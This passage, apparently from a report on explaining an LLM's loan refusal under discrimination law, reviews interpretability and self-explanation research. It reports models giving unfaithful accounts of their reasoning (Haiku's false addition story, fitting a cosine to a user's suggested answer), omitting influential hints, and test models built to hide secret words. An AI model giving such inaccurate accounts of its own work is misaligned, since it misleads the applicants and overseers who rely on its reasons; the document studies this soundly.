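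One way to cover a long text is to trace the influence of words instead of features. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that existing methods link each word a model writes directly to the prompt and ignore the influence of what it wrote in between, which their graphs include. Suppose the employment gap accounts for 60% of a sentence about unstable income, and that sentence accounts for 70% of the verdict. The gap then accounts for 42% of the verdict by this route, even if a direct comparison of prompt and verdict shows no influence.

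For Ms A.'s lender, such a graph could show which parts of the file influenced the reasoning and which parts of the reasoning influenced the verdict. But its nodes are pieces of text, so, like SHAP, it would not show how the model interpreted the gap. An expert could perhaps use it to find the decisive sentences and then draw feature graphs for those.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list the possible circuits. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

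Researchers tested every circuit in a network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR. An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from two algorithms for XOR to places in the network that might carry out each one. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". A match counted as perfect if changing the activations always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions, the usual test of a causal claim, therefore did not show which algorithm the network used.

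Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable by the field's current criteria. This is a problem for a lender that wants to tell Ms A. "the reason" for her refusal, because two experts might give different accounts that both pass the same tests. One might testify that the model combined her debt and her leave into a judgement about unstable income, and the other that it counted the leave separately.

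One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. It may be enough that it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. They mention that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. This reply would help Ms A. with some questions. If every acceptable circuit predicts that she would be refused less often without the leave, the lender can say that the leave counted against her without choosing between circuits. But if the circuits differ on whether the leave affected the decision through her income, the lender cannot tell her which is right.

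Another reply is that a language model is nothing like a network with six hidden neurons. The experiments give this some support. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, and a language model performs far more tasks than that. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why.

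Stricter criteria might reduce the number of competing explanations. In these experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues think it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal justification for whatever it omits. An attribution graph in which a quarter of the contribution comes from error nodes could not meet that requirement.

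In large models, the choice of transcoder also affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which imitate one layer each, on the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" With ordinary transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer version, these collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If that process also takes place in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works. Two experts using different transcoders could present a court with different accounts of the same run.

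### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes arise because a transcoder is only an approximation, so some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons. Because neurons are often polysemantic, many researchers had assumed that circuits made of them would be too large to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, based on experiments with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

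They tested whether a small set of neurons could account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They measured faithfulness by whether the choice survived when everything else was set to its average value, and completeness by whether setting the chosen neurons to their averages destroyed it. About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. The improvement came from measuring neurons at a different point inside the MLP and using a better method to estimate their influence.

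Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in a version of the model trained for chat. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's first choice of answer. The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different tool, so the two-step route is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

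A lender with an open-weight model would need no transcoder for this approach, and no reconstruction error would hide part of the decision. But the approach still treats attention patterns as fixed, and someone still has to choose which neurons to report. Of the two neurons in the group labelled "Dallas", one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. In Ms A.'s case, a neuron in a "maternity leave" group might respond mainly to sick leave, and the lender would have to decide whether the label was fair.

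Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say their follow-up system, ADAG, largely solves this by automating the work from tracing to description. If automatic descriptions proved reliable, explaining each refusal could take mostly computing time instead of hours of expert time. The lender would then need a way to check the descriptions, since an error in one could put a false reason in Ms A.'s letter.

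In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim to have automated the search for circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. On a form of arithmetic with remainders, they report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that preserved 91% of the models' performance. Their method leaves out circuits in attention, fails to reconstruct 15% to 20% of the variation in activations, and partly relies on the same kind of experiment both to find a circuit and to confirm it. The paper also gives two different ranges for how well circuits carry over from one model to another, so its figures need independent confirmation. The circuits also cover whole tasks rather than single decisions.

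### From Claude 3.5 Haiku to current models

Outsiders can already use circuit tracing on smaller models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and a website for exploring the graphs. A lender that used one of these models could try the method on Ms A.'s file without the developer's help.

The detailed case studies by Lindsey and colleagues are a weaker guide to the frontier models of 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model even then. Larger models seem harder to approximate. A transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model, while one with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% on Haiku. These are only two models, and better transcoders may have reduced these errors since, but we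 cannot assume that the success rate of one prompt in four on Haiku would hold for a larger model that reasons at length.

Most of those case studies concern single prompts, which is what a statement of reasons needs. The study of the model that favoured chocolate also revealed a general trait, since the features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the model, even those unrelated to the biases. A developer could use the same approach to look for a persistent tendency to penalise career breaks. Finding one would give Ms A. grounds for suspicion, but an expert would still have to show that it had affected her application.

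## Testing whether a protected attribute influenced the decision

The discrimination law Ms A. relies on determines what an expert would have to show about her application. Such laws forbid basing certain decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnic origin. American and European law distinguish treating someone worse because of the attribute from applying a neutral rule that happens to harm one group more.

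### Treatment and effect

Under American law, Ms A. would allege disparate treatment if the model refuses her more often because her seven-month gap was maternity leave. She would allege disparate impact if it penalises every seven-month gap alike, but more women than men have such gaps. The main evidence for disparate impact would be the refusal rates of men and women, so nobody would need to look inside the model.

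The EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination. Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, classes less favourable treatment for reasons of maternity as direct sex discrimination, so Ms A. would not have to argue that maternity leave is a proxy for sex. A lender can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Checking that applicants can repay is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the lender needs to count a past gap when it already knows Ms A.'s current income.

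The directive also shifts the burden of proof to the lender once Ms A. establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. In 1989, the EU's highest court ruled on a Danish pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women showed that they earned less on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A lender that cannot inspect its own model might face a similar burden, although a court would have to extend the reasoning from pay to credit. In American disparate treatment cases, the applicant generally keeps the burden of persuading the court.

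### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Until this year, an American credit applicant could rely on Regulation B for a claim based on effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumer lawyers, quotes the old commentary, under which a practice that hurt a protected group disproportionately could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The Supreme Court had developed this "effects test" for employment cases in the 1970s.

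The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, which forbids a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people based on a protected characteristic.

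Whether the model used the attribute therefore matters more than before, and mechanistic interpretability seems well suited to finding out. But showing that a model used an applicant's sex does not show that the lender intended it to. NCLC reads the new standard as requiring proof that the business intentionally treated people differently. A lender that did not know how its model made decisions would say that it had no such intent. The applicant could reply that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, and that the system the lender chose discriminated on that basis. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept. The lender's argument would be weaker if it kept using the model after being shown the evidence.

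A separate provision of Regulation B forbids lenders from assuming that a category of people will have children and lose income as a result. So it could matter a great deal whether the model treated Ms A.'s leave as a past loss of earnings or as a sign that she would have more children.

Other laws still allow claims based on effects. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages and for loans to improve or maintain a home, so an American Ms A. might have such a claim if she wanted the money for a new roof. For other personal loans, she would need a state law. Greenberg Traurig gives New York and Illinois as examples, and reports that New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of its own rule on the day the CFPB published its new rule. The duty to send adverse action notices has not changed.

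The rule may not last, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Housing groups sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule. The parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. A second suit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for NCLC, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that suit.

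### Four findings that are easy to confuse

An expert who reports that "the model used her maternity leave" could mean any of the following:

1. The leave can be decoded. A probe trained on the model's activations can tell files that mention maternity leave from files that do not.
2. A feature for the leave is active when the model processes Ms A.'s file.
3. Removing the leave, from the file or from the activations, changes the output or its probability.
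4. The leave changed Ms A.'s own outcome. Without it, the run that counted would have ended in approval.

Only the last two are about use, and none of the four implies the next. A model that reads competently will almost certainly represent a fact stated in the text, so decoding the leave from Ms A.'s file would prove very little.

An active feature may not represent what its label suggests. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran hospital notes through Google's Gemma 2 models and looked up the published labels of the active features. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs often responded to mentions of replaced heart valves, and one labelled as highway construction responded to words such as "bypass". They had to have the features relabelled using medical text. An expert would probably need to have features relabelled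 using loan files before telling a court that one of them stood for maternity.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), one of several recent attempts to study demographic bias by examining models' internals, notes that researchers have rarely applied interpretability tools to such bias systematically and across different tasks. Existing studies show that either internal or external evidence can indicate bias when the other does not.

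### Fair verdicts from a model that represents race

The mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found almost no racial difference in Gemma 3 12B's verdicts. The paper is a draft by two Bank of England researchers and does not represent the Bank's views. The model approved about 27% of the applications under typically Black names and about 27% under typically White names. It reached different verdicts in only 22 of the 1,500 matched pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

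The researchers subtracted the model's activations for the White names from those for the Black names and averaged the differences over all pairs. This average difference grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the model. They then added multiples of it to the activations for 32 applicants with White names whom the model had approved. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals.

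This is good evidence that the model's representation of race can affect its verdicts, but weak evidence that race affected the original verdicts. The average difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation, but the researchers added roughly 40% of an activation, far more than a change of name would. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer verdicts. Those differences were also much smaller, which may partly explain the contrast. The effect also varied by model. In Gemma, approvals of White applicants were the easiest to overturn, while in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, verdicts on Black applicants were. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention mostly made the output incoherent.

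In each of the 22 pairs, the change of name alone changed the verdict, because the software always took the higher-scoring answer rather than drawing one at random. Twelve Black applicants would have been approved under a White name. This does not prove that race was the reason, because swapping one White name for another might also change the verdict in a close case. But a lender could pass an audit of 1,500 pairs and still have refused an individual because of her name.

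### Unequal outputs that the race features do not explain

Ahsan and Wallace trained a classifier on SAE features to predict whether a patient was Black or White from the hospital's discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In each of the two models they tested, the most predictive feature responded both to mentions of African American identity and to stigmatising subjects such as cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

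When they amplified this feature, the share of cases in which the model judged that a patient might turn belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. From these results alone, an expert might conclude that race entered the models' decisions through the first feature.

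The researchers next tested the models on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether he was at risk of cocaine abuse. They wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes, and the models' scores for "yes" and "no" shifted by a statistically significant amount in all five combinations of model and task. They then set to zero all the features they had identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other. This changed the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by 0.01% to 2.9%. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five combinations and shrank slightly in two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four.

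Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complicated tasks race is spread over many features and entangled with medical concepts. Whatever the cause, an expert who had only suppressed the labelled features would have reported that race made almost no difference, even though changing one word in the notes showed that it did.

### Editing the attribute out

Other researchers have had more success by working with directions in activation space instead of SAE features. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, using real résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description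 of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still told the models not to discriminate. When the added text came from Meta's careers page, the gap between races was 6 to 9 points in the three commercial models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

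For four open-weight models, they removed the gaps from the inside. At each layer, they took the average activation for each of two groups and computed the direction u from one average to the other, after some rescaling. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During every later run, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the reading of v along u. If Ms A.'s file had a reading of 5 along a direction for sex and the midpoint was 2, the edit would subtract 3 along that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Every applicant would then have the same reading of 2.

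The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, yet they worked on real résumés. But Karvonen and Marks did not test pregnancy, and only the developer could apply the edit to a closed model.

Editing is less reliable in some other settings. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened and weakened features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that changing a feature for one kind of bias could also change another kind. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Given a full financial profile, the models set interest rates for Black applicants that were on average 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher than for otherwise identical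 White applicants. Adding or subtracting a direction for race reduced the average gap by about a third, and by about 70% at best, but never eliminated every difference. In one experiment, where the applicant's university was the only hint of race, the average gap fell by nearly half while the number of applicants with unequal rates rose from 58 to 72. A lender could report the smaller average gap as a success even though 14 more applicants would have had grounds for complaint.

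The favoured group also differs between studies. Every gap that appeared in the hiring experiments favoured Black and female candidates. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that some models consistently favour older and male loan applicants. Ms A.'s lender therefore cannot infer from the hiring studies that its model favours women.

### Proxies

A proxy is a fact that carries information about a protected attribute without stating it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Cook and Kazinnik compared Howard with Brigham Young University and found that the models' internal reading for race peaked at the university's name. However, Brigham Young is a Mormon university,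 so religion might have caused some of the difference in interest rates.

Karvonen and Marks built their edit without any information about universities, but found that it also removed most of the bias that universities caused. In their models, at least, names and universities seem to act partly through the same direction. If this were true of every proxy, one edit would deal with them all.

This may not hold for Ms A. Suppose her file also shows that she has worked part-time since her return. At a refusal rate of 62%, the score for "refuse" exceeds the score for "approve" by 0.49. Suppose the maternity leave contributes 0.3 of this gap through one direction, and the part-time work contributes 0.2 through another at right angles to the first. Deleting the first direction reduces the gap to 0.19 and the refusal rate to 55%. Deleting both removes the gap and brings the rate to about 50%. An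 expert who deleted only the first would leave the influence of the part-time work untouched.

The expert would then have to decide whether that influence is related to sex. Part-time work can mean lower earnings, which a lender may consider, but it can also suggest that the applicant is a mother. If the model represents both with a single direction, deleting it to remove the information about motherhood also removes the lawful information about earnings. Ahsan and Wallace raise the same problem for medicine, where removing information about race might also remove information about relevant symptoms.

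A stronger edit can ensure that no weighted sum of the activations reveals the attribute. The model might still recover it, because the MLPs in later layers compute more than weighted sums.

### Two versions of Ms A.'s file

The most direct test is to give the model two versions of Ms A.'s file, much as economists have long sent employers pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The lender can do this without access to the model's activations. Both versions keep the seven-month gap, but one gives the reason as maternity leave and the other as unpaid leave. Deleting the gap would instead test whether the model penalises gaps.

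The model refuses the original 62 times in 100 and the altered version 55 times. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07

The difference is 7 points, with a standard error of about 7 points. The data are compatible with any effect from a 7-point decrease in the refusal rate to a 21-point increase, so the test does not show whether the leave affected the rate.

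Now suppose the lender runs each version 1,000 times and gets the same two rates. The standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the plausible range for the difference is roughly 3 to 11 points, so the change of wording has clearly influenced the refusal rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, the lender would need about 770 runs of each version, which is practical for one disputed file.

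The lender still has to show that the reason for the leave, rather than the wording, made the difference. It could replace "maternity leave" with "leave after the birth of her child", which should not change the result. It could also try other reasons for the gap, such as a sabbatical or caring for a parent. If the results for two descriptions of maternity leave also differ by 7 points, the original difference is weak evidence that the reason mattered. The lender should choose these comparisons in advance, because if it tries 20 and none has a real effect, at least one is likely to look significant by chance.

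The lender should also test the model with the prompt it uses for real decisions. The models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt included a paragraph about the employer, so a test on a simplified loan file could miss bias that appears with the real one.

### Whether it changed her outcome

Even if the two refusal rates were known exactly, they would not show whether maternity leave changed the outcome of the single run that decided Ms A.'s application. Suppose the verdict is one token, and the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses her if it is below the refusal probability, which is 0.62 with maternity leave and 0.55 with unpaid leave. With a draw of 0.30, she would be refused in either case, but with a draw of 0.58, she would be refused only with maternity leave. Of the draws below 0.62, 7 in 62 fall between 0.55 and 0.62, so given that she was refused, there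 is an 11% chance that the maternity leave made the difference. The lender would know whether it did if it had recorded the draw.

A model that writes out its reasoning makes a separate random draw for every token, and there is no obvious way to match a run on one file with a run on the other. Without that matching, the two rates show only that the chance of a refusal turning into an approval is between 11% and 73%. The upper limit is 73% because the model approved the altered file in 45 of every 100 runs, so at most 45 of the 62 refusals could have turned into approvals.

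An expert who had the full record of the run could try to narrow this down by suppressing the leave in the activations and checking whether the verdict changed. But the model wrote its reasoning with the leave in its input. Keeping that text would preserve any effect the leave had already had on the reasoning, while having the model write new text would produce a different run.

Ms A. may not need this proof in Europe. She could argue that raising her chance of refusal from 55% to 62% because of maternity was itself less favourable treatment. If a court accepted the 1,000-run test as grounds for presuming discrimination, the lender would have to prove otherwise and would have the same difficulty reconstructing the run.

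### What internal evidence adds

The paired test is better evidence than an SAE or a graph for deciding whether the leave affected the refusal rate. It measures the effect on the output directly and works on a closed model, and Ms A.'s expert can repeat it for as long as the model remains available.

Internal evidence helps when the lender cannot change an applicant's sex in the text without changing other things. A file may hint at her sex in many places, including her occupation and the way she writes, and rewriting them all would change more than her sex. An expert could instead edit the model's representation of sex and measure the refusal rate again, as Karvonen and Marks did with universities. An expert can also find proxies to test by looking at what activates the model's features. The link between race and a feature for cocaine, for example, would have been hard to guess otherwise.

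Internal evidence may also point to bias that the current prompt does not trigger. For this reason, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* recommends that regulators require both kinds of test. Cook and Kazinnik also want regulators to supplement ordinary fair-lending audits with tools that examine a model's internals. Such evidence would help a lender choose a model, but it would help Ms A. less, because she needs to know what happened under the prompt the lender used.

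### Whether a silent feature clears the lender

If Ms A. complains and the lender answers that its expert found no active feature for maternity leave, a court should give that finding little weight. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* searched four layers of Gemma 3 with published SAEs and found no feature that represented race, even though adding the average racial difference to the activations could reverse the model's verdicts. The paper suggests that race may be spread over many features, or that SAEs with about 16,000 features were too small to isolate it, and warns that feature audits could create a false sense of security. Ahsan and Wallace did find race features, but suppressing them left most of the racial gap in place.

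A paired test could help the lender more. If the lender ran each version of the file 10,000 times and got nearly the same refusal rate for both, it could rule out an effect larger than about 1.4 percentage points. Together with similar results for other wordings and other applicants, this would be a serious answer to a claim of direct discrimination. It would not answer a claim that the model penalises all employment gaps and so disadvantages women, because both versions of the file contain the gap.

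## Checking the reasons the model gives for itself

The easiest way for the lender to get a statement of reasons is to ask the model. After the refusal, it could send a second request, "Explain this decision to the applicant", and within seconds receive an answer such as: "We could not approve your loan because your monthly repayments of 1,050 euros are 42% of your net income and our limit is 40%. With repayments of 1,000 euros, you would have been within the limit."

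A text like this, in which a model gives reasons for its own output, is called a self-explanation. It reads much like what the law requires. It is about Ms A., it names the figures, and she can understand it and dispute it. The lender can produce it on time without the weights or an expert. But it may not describe the process that produced the decision. The model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by producing likely next tokens, and when an applicant at 42% is refused under a 40% limit, the likely explanation is that she exceeded the limit. A clerk who had read only the file and the verdict could have written the same letter. After one of the 38 approvals, the model might explain just as fluently that her income is steady and the excess trivial.

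Reasoning that the model writes before its verdict, known as chain of thought, is more likely to have caused the verdict than an explanation written afterwards, because the model processes that text when it computes the verdict. But the model may write reasoning that supports a verdict it was already likely to give, and a fact may influence the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

### Two false accounts of a calculation

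Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did simple arithmetic. When asked to add 36 and 59, it answered 95. The attribution graph contained two parallel routes that together produced this answer. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

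When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training data that people had written about their own method. A model that has read many refusal letters may likewise have learned that lenders cite debt ratios.

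In a case more worrying for a lender, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot compute that cosine directly, but the user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. According to the graph, it got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its answer away from 0.8. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could compute, the model carried out the calculation it described and kept to the correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

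A loan prompt could contain a similar hint, such as a note from a branch manager who doubts the application. The model might refuse the loan because of the note but cite debt ratios in its explanation.

In both cases, mechanistic interpretability showed that a stated reason was false, which is something the law needs. This is easier than establishing the true reason, because the expert only has to find that the output depended on something the explanation left out. An incomplete graph may be enough for that. Still, Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the result before they looked. Their graph also does not show why the model attended to the suggested answer. A lender could have discovered the problem without a graph, since the model's working changed to fit whatever answer the user suggested.

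### How often models disclose what influenced them

Researchers have tested stated reasons on a larger scale by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. They check whether removing the hint changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' explanations could omit hints that had changed their answers. In 2025, an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found such omissions in models that reason at length before answering.

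*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measures false attributions as well as omissions. The researchers gave models questions with a user's suggested answer and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in those four runs. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted the answer, or had adopted it but also gave it in at least three of the four runs. They did not score the cases in between. An omission is a failure to name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution is the naming of a non-influential one. The main score, balanced accuracy, is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that never names anything scores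 0.5, the same as one that guesses.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 71% when the suggestion had changed its answer and 65% when it had not, so its statements were almost uninformative about the suggestion's effect.

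The test works best for facts that decide an answer outright. It works poorly for Ms A.'s maternity leave, because the model still refuses 55% of the time when her file mentions unpaid leave instead. With four runs of that altered file, the test would label the maternity leave influential 24% of the time, label it non-influential 39% of the time and leave it unscored 37% of the time, so the label would depend mostly on chance.

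Training makes models' reports of what they relied on considerably more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses, corrected only the line about what the model had relied on, and trained the models on the result. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. Four open models reached scores of 0.85 to 0.90. Across six kinds of supplied information, the trained Qwen3 8B still erred in 339 of 2,121 responses, about one in six. It hardly improved on notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each request. A lender might well put its guideline there.

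A lender also cannot assume that a fact the model acknowledges in its reasoning will appear in the letter. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 for the reasoning but only 0.50 for its final answers. The reasoning may be getting less useful as a check, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had become harder to tell from a model's reasoning what the model was doing.

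Ms A. might also ask whether another document would have changed the decision, but models are poor at predicting this. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that handle both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received part of the input, was asked what it would answer if it had everything, and then received the rest. When models named a film's genres from only its poster or only its plot summary, adding the missing half changed the answer for a median of 70% of films. The median rate of change that models predicted was no higher than 10% on any of the four tasks. The wording of the request was partly responsible, because it described repeating the same answer as normal. Without that remark, two models predicted changes for 32% of films instead of 10%.

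A model may not know itself any better than an outsider does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, then trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Earlier results conflict, and Javadov and colleagues cite work in which self-explanations did help observers to predict a model's behaviour. A self-explanation may therefore be a well-informed guess, but the lender has little reason to assume that it draws on knowledge only the model has.

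### Turning activations into sentences

Several new methods produce sentences from a model's activations instead of asking the model for its reasons. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes one to address the problem that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholders in the oracle's prompt and, early in its computation, change its activation h at each placeholder to

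h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the model under study. The scaling gives the added part the same length as h. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text was positive or which words came next.

*Activation Oracles* tested its oracles on models with planted secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But the paper reports that oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they were not trained to express uncertainty. It also acknowledges that the answers do not explain the mechanism.

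A further problem is that an oracle can reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). If an expert asked whether the maternity leave had counted against Ms A., the oracle might answer "yes" only because it had recovered the words "maternity leave" and guessed that the leave had counted against her.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does not need to be given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method, in which one language model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as with an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual score, which is the share of the variation among activations that the reconstructions capture.

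Self-explanations lack an automatic check, and the reconstruction test only partly supplies one because, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out, it does not penalise false additions. An NLA's description of an activation from Ms A.'s file might read "seven-month gap, maternity leave, likely to have more children". If the second model ignores the last phrase when it rebuilds the activation, the phrase does not affect the score, whether or not it is true. Yet an American lender that refused her on that assumption would have broken Regulation B.

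*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick the true description of an activation over an alternative. The monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different activation. Its accuracy was only 56% to 64%, where chance is 50%, when the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four false claims.

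Longer training does not solve this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that the rate of false claims about the input did not fall as training continued in tests on Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details, and it proposes a training method that adds them more slowly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that descriptions became substantially more accurate after a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Applying these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague.

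### Whether the sentences name a cause

Even an accurate description may not answer Ms A.'s question. In a test by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3 8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a language model judged from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. The judge's scores stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help on this one. One explanation the paper considers is that activations contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

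Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reached a similar result with behaviour from real conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

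The study did not allow interventions, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. Its result is therefore not an argument against suppressing a feature and measuring the refusal rate again.

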